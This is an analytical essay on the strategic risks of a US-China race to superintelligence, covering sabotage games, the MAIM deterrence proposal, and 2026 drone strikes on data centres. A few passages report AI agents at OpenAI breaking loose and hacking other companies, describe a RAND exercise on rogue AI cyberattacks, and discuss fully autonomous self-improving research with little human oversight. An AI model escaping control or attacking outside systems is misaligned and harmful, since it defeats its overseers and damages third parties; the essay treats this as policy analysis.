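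In the second finding of the paper's revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, war is still unlikely, but the comparison between preserving a monopoly and preventing one now refers to "preventive attacks" instead of preventive war. The change is useful because an attack need not start a war. A government might corrupt a rival's training run without provoking any open response, so there could be a good deal of sabotage even if war is unlikely.

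### Games in which both sides sabotage

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. He models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated. Cooperation produces the most economic growth in his model, but the equilibrium, where neither country can do better by changing only its own choice, is mutual sabotage.

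This result follows from a game in which two countries each choose once and cannot enforce promises. Sabotage must also be the better choice whether the rival holds back or commits sabotage itself. If a government expected its sabotage to fail, or expected retaliation to do more damage than the sabotage prevented, it might prefer to hold back, and the dilemma would disappear. Because the game is played only once, later retaliation can affect the choice only if the payoffs already include the damage it would do.

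Root then makes the game more realistic by adding "wonder weapons" that result from AGI, then repeated rounds, and then the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition worse. He finds some hope only when he includes risks that both countries share, such as the misuse of AI or the loss of control over it. As those risks accumulate, they could give both countries a reason to cooperate.

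Repetition makes matters worse, even though players who expect to meet again usually have a reason to behave. That reason exists only if a player who is betrayed can punish the betrayal later. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers, each of whom would like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on punishing a betrayal later, because whoever is betrayed will be dead. A country that thinks AGI would give its rival permanent control has a similar problem.

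*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND study, is less pessimistic, but it models a race in which neither country can attack. Each country can develop AGI carefully or speed up by neglecting safety. Speeding up improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country does it, both suffer harm from the more dangerous system.

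Suppose that the first country to build AGI gets 10 and the second gets 2. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 6. If only one speeds up, its chance of winning rises to three in four. The result depends on the size of the shared cost:

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one speeds up | 7 for the faster, 3 for the slower | 5 for the faster, 1 for the slower |
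| Both speed up | 5 each | 3 each |

With a shared cost of 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by speeding up whatever the other does, so both speed up and each gets 5 instead of 6. With a shared cost of 3, a country does worse by speeding up if its rival is careful, so both can stay careful. But if each expects the other to speed up, both will, and each gets only 3. The problem in this case is trust, and Abraham and colleagues think reliable ways for the countries to check on each other could help solve it.

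Fear of domination gives a government reason to move fast, because it widens the gap between winning and losing, while fear of losing control of AI gives it reason to be cautious, because both sides would suffer the harm. If both governments mainly feared losing control, they would have much less reason to threaten each other, provided that each could see what the other was doing.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, in each of which AGI might arrive. If the advantage of winning outweighs the danger, cooperation gets harder as AGI becomes more likely to arrive soon, because the ordinary benefits of careful development count for less. If the danger outweighs the advantage, their equation for countries that stick to one strategy implies that caution becomes more attractive as AGI approaches. The last few months before AGI could therefore be the most dangerous period or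 the best time for an agreement, depending on how a government weighs the advantage against the danger.

### What leaders believe

In their model, both countries see the same risks and rewards, but real governments may not. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes the strategic situation as it is from the situation as leaders see it. He argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do. Fearon's doubts about AGI's military power, for instance, would not reassure a government that didn't share them.

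The same is true of nearly everything in the worked example. A government deciding whether to attack has only its own estimates of how far its share will fall, whether an attack would work and how the rival would respond. An error in any of them could lead it to start a war that the facts did not justify, or to forgo an attack that would have been worthwhile by the formula.

These errors could arise if, for example, an American official regarded a new model as a commercial product while a Chinese official counted it as part of the American arsenal. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts consistently linked the company's abilities to the power of the American state.

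Better information would correct some of these mistakes, though it wouldn't always make an attack less likely. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the danger is greatest during a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge one another, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. But in the worked example, with a nuclear risk of 1 per cent, a government that is 40 per cent sure of the shift will wait, and the same government will attack if new evidence makes it 80 per cent sure and it has to decide at once. The forum post on AI and war favours transparency overall but notes that learning more about a rival's progress could make a country more worried.

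Clark sees a similar dilemma for people who advise governments about AI. They may think leaders should know how powerful the technology could become, but according to Burdette and Demelash's findings, leaders who believe this are more likely to attack. He doesn't think keeping leaders ignorant is an obvious answer. The risk is a good reason for advisers to be careful about claiming that AGI will give one country decisive and permanent power, particularly when arguing for a bigger budget.

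## How is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction supposed to work, and would it?

A government that fears a rival's AI project may be tempted to attack it, and the rival may hurry because it expects the attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed using the threat of such attacks as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They hope that no great power will try to gain sole control of superintelligence if each knows its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

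### From a bid for superintelligence to mutual restraint

The argument starts from the idea that a rival has a reason to stop an AI project whether it expects the project to go well or badly. If the project goes well, the rival fears being dominated, and if it goes badly, the rival fears a loss of control over the AI.

Both dangers would be greatest during what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the paper's critics, distinguishes this from today's research, in which AI helps people. A recursion could run with hardly any human supervision and turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close, so the paper singles it out as something to deter.

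Sabotage looks easy because frontier AI development depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A laboratory could fix some of these weaknesses, but the effort would slow it down in the race against its rivals.

If all that is right, a government planning a recursion has to assume that its rivals will wreck the project before it succeeds, so it has much less reason to start. Unlike an ordinary threat of attack, this one is mutual, because the United States would threaten Chinese data centres and accept that China can do the same to American ones. Since neither could race ahead, both would have some reason to negotiate a slower route. Hendrycks and Khoja want the arrangement to last only some years, until governments can move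 to one they can verify better.

The paper proposes several measures to make Mutual Assured AI Malfunction safer. Governments would spell out a ladder of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistakes tampering with a training run for the start of a war. They would build data centres far from cities, so that attacks would kill fewer people. They would improve their cyber sabotage, since a government that can stop a project with code has less need of missiles. They would also open their projects to some inspection, so that rivals could tell a data centre running a recursion from one answering customers' questions.

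MAIM works only if each side's project stays vulnerable to the other, so its supporters ask governments not to harden AI development in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney writes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want the laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. This is hard to reconcile with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because it would be difficult to design security that stops a terrorist group but lets in Chinese intelligence.

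### Acting before the event

The name invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two threats work differently:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence |
| When a state carries it out | After the attack has begun | Before the feared system exists |
| What it destroys | The attacker's country | The AI project, at least at first |
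| What the state has to know | That missiles are coming, and from where | How far the project has got and what its owner intends |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Each side's population | Each side's laboratories and data centres |

Under MAD, a government loses little by waiting to confirm that an attack is real, because its submarines and missiles will survive the first strike. Under MAIM, a government that waits for proof may miss its chance to act. It has to detect the project early and then judge whether the owner is seeking dominance or building a better product, which no instrument can show in the way that radar shows incoming missiles.

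In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD effective. They find four missing from MAIM: a clear red line, visibility, attribution (knowing who attacked) and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether a state could still retaliate after being hit, whether its attack would succeed, and whether it could lose control of the technology itself.

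Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because the parallel with mutual assured destruction was only meant to help explain the idea. MAIM does not depend on retaliation, since states disrupt a project when they see it as an imminent threat, not in response to an attack. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They are right about retaliation, and this answers a good part of the list.

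They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a project whoever the saboteur is. That is true if sabotage is only meant as an obstacle. But elsewhere in the essay they want to use early, mild sabotage to signal to the rival that it has crossed a line, which requires the rival to know who is responsible.

### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM both as the situation great powers are already in and as one they should work to preserve. Delaney separates these two claims, either of which could be right without the other. Descriptive MAIM is the forecast that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the recommendation that the United States and China advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage, because that is the safest likely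 path.

For the forecast to come true, three things have to happen, and Delaney puts a probability on each:

- China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 per cent).
- If so, China responds with enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. If each were ten points higher, the result would be 39 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, 15 per cent. The reasons for doubt are more informative than these figures. Many influential people in China are sceptical that today's kind of AI will scale up to superintelligence, so Beijing may not recognise the danger. China has also issued many "final warnings" with little consequence, so Washington may not believe the next one. And a six-month delay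 is a much weaker result than a lasting regime, which Delaney thinks would depend on verification.

Recommending MAIM requires a different kind of argument, because it means comparing MAIM with the alternatives. To estimate the value of a successful MAIM regime, Delaney multiplies the chance of solving alignment, given the extra time from the slowdown, by the value of a future that America shares with China. He values an American race the same way, but with less time to solve alignment and a future that America dominates.

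Suppose that the extra time MAIM allows raises the chance of solving alignment from 50 to 80 per cent, and that an American who values an American-led future at 1 values a shared one at 0.7. MAIM is then worth 0.56 if it works, and the race is worth 0.5. If a nuclear war is worth 0, MAIM is the better choice only if its risk of causing one is below about 11 per cent. If the chance of solving alignment in a race were only 20 per cent, the acceptable risk would rise to 64 per cent. These figures favour the race, because they leave out the chance that it could itself lead to war. People who agree about how governments behave can still disagree about MAIM, because those who think alignment is nearly hopeless without a long pause will accept much more danger to get one.

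### Noticing a breakthrough in time

Both versions of MAIM need governments to see what their rivals are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default, and says its stability depends on whether each side has enough visibility and ability to sabotage. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can see enough. They can watch chips, computing power and data centres, he points out, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new architectures and ways of learning more from less data. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less than American frontier models and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

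The work is also spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States, some of them with several sites. He thinks spying is easier for China, because American laboratories are more open and less secure. A project that expects sabotage also has good reason to hide its progress or spread false reports that it is behind.

A government might therefore see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new architecture and do nothing until it was too late.

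If real recursions are rare, many alarms would be false even with very good intelligence. Suppose a spy agency catches nine out of ten recursions and raises a false alarm in one out of every twenty years without one. If the chance of a real recursion in any year is 5 per cent, only about 49 per cent of alarms would be genuine. Over ten years without a recursion, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40 per cent, or 64 per cent if two countries were watching each other.

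Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true but a weak defence. A frightened government might attack even without a plan for sabotage, but it can act on a false alarm much more easily if it has prepared the tools and adopted a doctrine of acting early.

Their argument about timing is better. They say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. If so, a government can check an alarm before it does anything drastic, and most false alarms should be caught in time. Arnold worries about a much faster takeoff, the kind that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes as taking minutes, hours or days. Nobody knows which is right, but in either case a government can use only the time that remains after it detects the recursion.

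Events at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how long the delay can be. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that AI agents began breaking loose inside the company in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that things had been much worse than the first announcements implied. A foreign intelligence service might have known sooner. But these agents were attacking outsiders over the internet, and a recursion that stayed inside one company's data centres would leave far fewer traces. If a recursion took six months, a delay of two or three months would use up much of the warning time.

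Chip counts are also becoming a poorer guide to what a project can do. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), describes how the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Two governments might agree to treat any project with more than 100,000 advanced chips as a threat. If better algorithms then halved the number needed each year, a project with 12,500 chips could do the same work three years later, and nobody would be watching it. The governments could lower the limit each year, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and laboratories keep many of their best algorithms secret.

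A spy inside the laboratory would not settle the matter either, because developers have trouble judging their own models. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework, in one of its models (Bilge, 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A rival government with a few stolen documents is unlikely to judge a model better than the company that has full access to it.

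Arnold's objection therefore still holds despite the reply, and the evidence from 2026 strengthens it. Inspections would help if governments could agree to them. Without inspections, MAIM requires officials to make an enormous decision based on the kind of evidence that has misled them before.

### Drawing the line

Wildeford and Delaney also raise the "salami slicing problem". A country could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seems worth a crisis, like Schelling's child who goes into the water a little at a time. It is then unclear when a rival such as China should act.

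Hendrycks and Khoja first reply that the paper does name a red line, the intelligence recursion, in which AI research becomes fully autonomous. This line is less definite than it sounds. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving itself have arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. A laboratory could also avoid crossing the line by having a few people approve the machines' decisions. If those people approved everything, the research would be nearly as fast and nearly as dangerous as fully autonomous research.

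Their second reply is that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Delaney gives a similar example. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before someone shot it down, and Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that its jets would never be shot down.

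This reply is right about deterrence in general, so Wildeford and Delaney can't dismiss MAIM just because its red lines are blurred. But its examples involve acts that everybody can see. If hackers black out the American power grid, both governments will know about it, and only the response will be in doubt. With a recursion, there would also be doubt about the act. A Chinese leader who isn't sure what the Americans are doing and an American leader who isn't sure what China would object to could easily misunderstand each other.

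Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks and greater transparency to make the red lines clearer over time. David Abecassis had already found a problem with this in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To get inspections in the first place, it would have to threaten targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets with no connection to AI. Abecassis considers such a threat unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

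He would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A comment defending the MAIM paper, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, similarly suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data centre. Construction is far easier to see than the use of a finished building. But earlier lines forbid a lot of harmless activity, and a government that gave up large data centres would lose medical research and profitable businesses as well as superintelligence. Supporters of MAIM therefore have to choose between a line that forbids only the dangerous activity, which rivals can hardly see, and a visible line that forbids far more. Hendrycks and Khoja want to begin with the narrower line and move it earlier if it proves too late, which assumes that the rivals will get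 a second chance.

### Carrying out the threat

Abecassis argues that sabotage would usually delay an AI project rather than stop it, which falls short of the "assured" malfunction in MAIM's name. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier copy. He has also taken part in a handful of war games in which the American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down but neither stopped, though he admits that the sample is limited. The threat has to deter a rival even if it is uncertain how much time a real attack would gain.

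A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Let G be what sole control of superintelligence would be worth to a state, C the cost of trying to build it, and s the chance that sabotage stops the project for good. The state will go ahead if

(1 − s)G > C

If the prize is worth ten times the cost of pursuing it, sabotage has to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to make the attempt not worthwhile, and at a hundred times the cost, more than 99 per cent. MAIM's supporters describe the prize as complete and permanent dominance, and the more seriously a government takes that description, the harder it is to deter. Sabotage that only delayed a project would still have some deterrent value if it let other countries catch up, since most of the prize's value lies in being the only country with such an AI.

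In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published soon after the MAIM paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe that a state loses much the same thing by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and see what happens. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A rival determined to race would have to spend money on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If saboteurs concentrated on recursions, the rival might choose less risky methods. And if it ignored every warning and kept fortifying its laboratories, other states would learn something about its intentions. These are real benefits, and the war games that Abecassis describes are consistent with the first. But they would only make the race slower and more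 expensive, which is far less than the restraint promised in the original paper.

Fear of retaliation might also deter states from sabotaging a rival's AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite essentially the same threat as evidence that vague red lines work. But if it has kept China and Russia from attacking the American power grid, it may also keep China from attacking American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja can't easily use the threat to defend vague red lines without also considering whether it would deter sabotage.

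American policy could make such sabotage harder to threaten. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap, and recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Such a commitment would be normal for a government, but it would threaten the rivals that MAIM relies on to keep the United States in check.

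Delaney offers the best answer on credibility. A state could start with small acts of sabotage and escalate gradually, rather than going straight from verbal threats to a missile strike, and each step would make the next one easier to believe. Rendall and colleagues also allow that a state might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself explosively. But they find it hard to imagine either power going to war over activity that looks harmless. The threat is therefore most believable when the evidence is clearest, but the evidence is likely to be poor in the long period before recursive self-improvement, when there is still time to stop it gently.

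### Does MAIM invite the war it fears?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worry that a state acting on poor intelligence might sabotage a rival too early and start a needless conflict. They also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, the state that pursues total dominance is the one coercing everybody else, and the threat of sabotage only preserves a balance of power.

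That reply works for a state that is making a bid for dominance, but not for a company that wants to sell a better model or a government that believes it is only keeping up. Both sides in a race can sincerely believe that their own project is defensive and their rival's is a bid for power, and MAIM permits each to act on that belief. Hendrycks and Khoja expect international norms to become more tolerant of sabotage as officials grasp the danger. Such a norm would be hard to confine to recursions, because the government judging whether a project is dangerous would usually be the one that wants to stop it.

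MAIM's proponents have a stronger reply: the danger of war comes from superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Without agreed escalation steps, a frightened state might go straight to missiles. Russia, which has little AI of its own, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A government that can damage a project quietly has an alternative to bombing it, and one that has discussed the steps beforehand is less likely to misread the first one. This is a good argument for keeping communication channels open and data centres away from cities, but a weaker one for threatening sabotage, because governments could do both without making that threat.

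Critics such as Arnold overstate the risk of a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. In a nuclear war, striking first might destroy the missiles that the enemy would use to strike back. Wrecking a Chinese data centre would leave China's hackers and missiles intact, so China could still wreck an American one the next day. The comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article makes the same point. Neither side gains much protection by striking first, unless it also attacks the other's armed forces or the AI it targets already runs much of the other's defences.

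Rendall and colleagues point out that covert sabotage is also dangerous because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. Each side could then believe that it would win, which is one of the conditions under which bargaining fails. MAIM requires the great powers to plant this kind of access in each other's systems and keep it secret until they need it.

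Some of the critics have since proposed other ways to achieve stability. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*. Resilience would mean making AI systems harder to disrupt, whereas MAIM depends on them staying fragile.

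Governments may protect their AI projects against sabotage whatever they think of MAIM, because they don't want to be vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider what would happen if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. The less escalatory options would no longer work, and a state that still wanted to stop its rival could threaten only missile strikes.

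## What would an attack gain, and what might follow it?

A strike on a data centre destroys machines and may kill people, but it is unlikely to destroy an AI model. Developers can keep copies of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in several places at little cost, and the engineers still know how they built it. An attack would therefore usually delay a project rather than end it, as Abecassis argued about sabotage, unless the attacker is ready to strike again each time the rival rebuilds.

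### How long would the delay be?

Suppose an attack destroys a share f of the computing power that a project can use, and the owner needs T months to replace it. If the project carries on with whatever is left, and is still unfinished when the new machines arrive, then

delay = f × T

Losing half the computing power for a year would cost six months of work.

An attacker could easily overestimate f. AI companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and after an attack they could move those chips to research. A company that splits its chips evenly between the two could lose half of them and continue its research at full speed, if it were willing to cut off its customers. A government that thought superintelligence was within reach might well order the company to do so.

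T depends on how fast the owner can get chips, buildings and electricity, and on whether anyone will sell to it. Better algorithms also make up for some of the lost hardware. If they halve the number of chips needed for the same work each year, as in the earlier example, a project that loses half its chips can do as much after a year as it could before the attack, without replacing any. It would still be behind where it would have been without the attack.

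An attack would also achieve less once the model is finished and copied, because the owner can run it somewhere else. Losing chips would still limit how many copies the owner can run, which would be a real setback if the plan was to have thousands of them doing AI research.

### Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. On 14 October they hit an unfinished one belonging to Sberbank, the country's largest bank and its other leading AI developer. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, describes the strikes as apparently aimed at Russia's plans for AI. If so, they are the closest yet to the attacks this debate is about, although Ukraine says it was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data sites.

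The overall damage was modest. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), the facilities held roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity. Most services were working again a month later, though full repairs could take up to six months. By the formula, losing 11 per cent of capacity for six months amounts to losing about 20 days of national computing. Yandex recovered 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data. According to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026), the rest is gone because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform.

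But the national average is a poor guide to the effect on AI. Yandex kept all three of its supercomputers, which train its language models, at two of the sites. In mid-October, Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) reported that all three had probably suffered serious damage and that replacing their Nvidia chips could take years. If so, f would be close to 1 for Yandex's training, and the delay would be years instead of weeks. Yandex then announced that the machines were unharmed and that it had moved them elsewhere, but the company has an obvious interest in playing down the damage. Either way, Ukraine could hardly have known the result in advance.

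### When a long delay is possible

An attack would do the most lasting harm to a country that has few good chips, keeps them in a few places and can't easily buy more. Russia fits this description well. Yandex's supercomputers run on a chip that Nvidia launched in 2020. The IT expert Mikhail Klimarev told Reuters that Russian buyers have to import such equipment indirectly and at high cost from sellers who aren't afraid of sanctions.

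Large sites also take a long time to build. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center* (2026) says Sberbank signed the memorandum for its new data centre in December 2020 and expected to finish construction in early 2027. A country that lost several such sites at once, while its rivals blocked the sale of chips, could fall years behind.

China shares some of Russia's difficulty in buying the best chips, so a successful attack might set it back further than a similar attack on the United States would. But China has dozens of companies working on advanced AI. An attacker who wanted a long delay would have to hit many of them, probably more than once, and each new round would look more like a war against China than an operation against one project.

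### What the extra time is worth

A delay of a few months may not be worth fighting for. In the earlier worked example, a state whose share of a prize was about to fall from 0.6 to 0.2 could get 1.9 by waiting, but only about 1.8 by attacking if the attack postponed the fall by two years. It would do better to wait even if there were no risk of nuclear war. Attacking becomes the better choice only when the delay reaches almost two and a half years, far longer than the estimated six months for repairing Yandex's data centres.

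The example assumes that the declining state does nothing useful with the time it gains. If it could catch up with its rival, or build defences that made the rival's AI less threatening, a shorter delay might be enough.

For someone who mainly fears loss of control, slowing a Chinese project by a year helps only if people use the year to make AI safer. If American laboratories carry on at full speed, the disaster may happen in America instead. On this view, an exchange of attacks that slowed both countries could even be better than an attack that slowed only China, provided the exchange did not escalate.

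### Retaliation in kind, and beyond it

The war between Russia and Ukraine gives some reason to doubt that it would. Russian forces had been targeting Ukrainian data centres since mid-September, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). On 25 September they damaged a data centre in a Kyiv office building, but its owner, the telecoms company Datagroup, kept its services running from backup sites. The next day they hit a second company's data centre, and its shutdown interrupted several television channels, as Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) reports.

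Ukraine's strikes on Yandex came less than two weeks later. On 19 October a Russian ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at a Datagroup data centre beyond repair, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

These countries were already at war and had bombed each other's refineries and power stations, so we can't infer from the strikes whether an attack on a data centre would start a war between the United States and China. But the strikes make it hard to believe that a capable state would accept such an attack without responding.

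Retaliation strictly in kind might not satisfy the victim. Suppose America has five times as many AI chips as China and destroys a quarter of China's. If China destroys the same number of American chips, America loses only 5 per cent of its total. To do equal damage to American AI, China would have to destroy five times as many chips as it lost, or hit another target that mattered as much. Hu Xijin's list of targets, for example, included American military bases.

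Deaths could also push a government to respond more strongly. The attack on Kyiv on 25 September killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child, and TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that internet disruption affected 100,000 households. The drone attack on the city where Sberbank is building its data centre killed one person and damaged several homes. The site is close to a nuclear power plant. Reuters reported no damage to the plant, but a small error could have caused a radiation emergency.

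### Blaming the wrong culprit

A state might hope to avoid retaliation by sabotaging a project in secret. But the victim may blame someone else, or blame the saboteur for something it didn't do.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which participants acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the president's most senior security advisers. They had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favored very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, and the responses were incompatible, so they couldn't hedge by doing a little of each. Many also thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it might have spread too far for any effective response.

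If the United States mistook a rogue AI's actions for China's and struck China, the strike would do nothing to stop the AI, and it would make an enemy of a country whose help the United States might badly need. Such confusion is plausible. OpenAI's own agents were hacking other companies in the summer of 2026, and if a Chinese laboratory had been among the victims, Beijing could reasonably have suspected the American government.

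Ordinary accidents cause a similar problem. Suppose a laboratory's large training runs fail for innocent reasons twenty times for every time a foreign state sabotages one. If investigators catch every real case but wrongly suspect sabotage in a tenth of the innocent ones, two out of three of their accusations will be false. A policy of threatening sabotage makes false accusations more likely, because each side has been told to expect sabotage. A third country that wanted to slow down both the United States and China could also exploit the policy by damaging one country's project and letting the other take the blame.

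### Host countries and Taiwan

AI companies also build data centres abroad, so a state might attack a country that has no AI project of its own. In March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. Two of the three zones in Amazon's cloud region in the Emirates went offline. According to the Uptime Institute, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

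Iran's attack on Amazon cloud facilities disrupted banking, payments and food delivery, and Iran later threatened data centres throughout the region. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

A government that hosts another country's computing makes some of that country's enemies its own. It may demand protection, which could draw its allies into a war. Or it may refuse to host the data centres, which would push more of the computing back to the country that owns it and make it easier to attack in one place.

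Taiwan is a more dangerous case because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely on the island. If the United States attacked Chinese data centres, China could respond by blockading Taiwan, which would probably slow American AI much more than losing a few buildings would. China might also blockade Taiwan first, to stop an American project without touching American soil. Either way, an argument about AI would become part of a territorial dispute that both countries have long been preparing to fight over.

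Some evidence on supply disruptions comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about possible futures of AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years, in which supply disruptions slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

### What the threat does before anyone attacks

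Threats can change a rival's behaviour even if nobody carries them out. Russia's reaction to the October strikes suggests how a country might respond when it expects further attacks. Yandex moved its supercomputers to new sites, and the digital ministry began talks with the military about protecting data centres. Under a decree President Putin had issued in August, the state can take over the administration of poorly protected facilities.

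Protecting data centres costs money. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) says that companies expected higher prices for servers and cloud services, partly for this reason. Protection also brings commercial AI under closer government control. A rival who sees soldiers around a data centre will find it harder to believe that the work inside is peaceful.

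Dispersal was fairly easy for Yandex. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said the three machines work independently and can be in different places. A frontier laboratory that needs a huge number of chips to work together would lose more by splitting them up. It might do so anyway if it expected an attack, which would slow the project and mean that foreign inspectors could hardly keep track of it. Secrecy has the same drawback, because a company that stops announcing its results for fear of sabotage deprives the other side of evidence that might have reassured it.

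Whether a threat makes a rival hurry depends on what triggers the attack. Suppose a project can take a careful route that lasts 24 months or a fast one that lasts 12, and that each month carries a 3 per cent chance of attack. The chance of finishing before an attack is then:

| When the rival attacks | Careful route | Fast route |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% |
| At any time, whichever route the project takes | 48% | 69% |
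| Only if the project takes the fast route | 100% | 69% |

Developers have a reason to be careful if only reckless projects risk attack, but if any advanced project may be attacked, they have a reason to hurry, because a shorter project spends less time in danger. This is Schelling's point about assurance again, and such assurance works only if the threatening state can tell a careful project from a reckless one.

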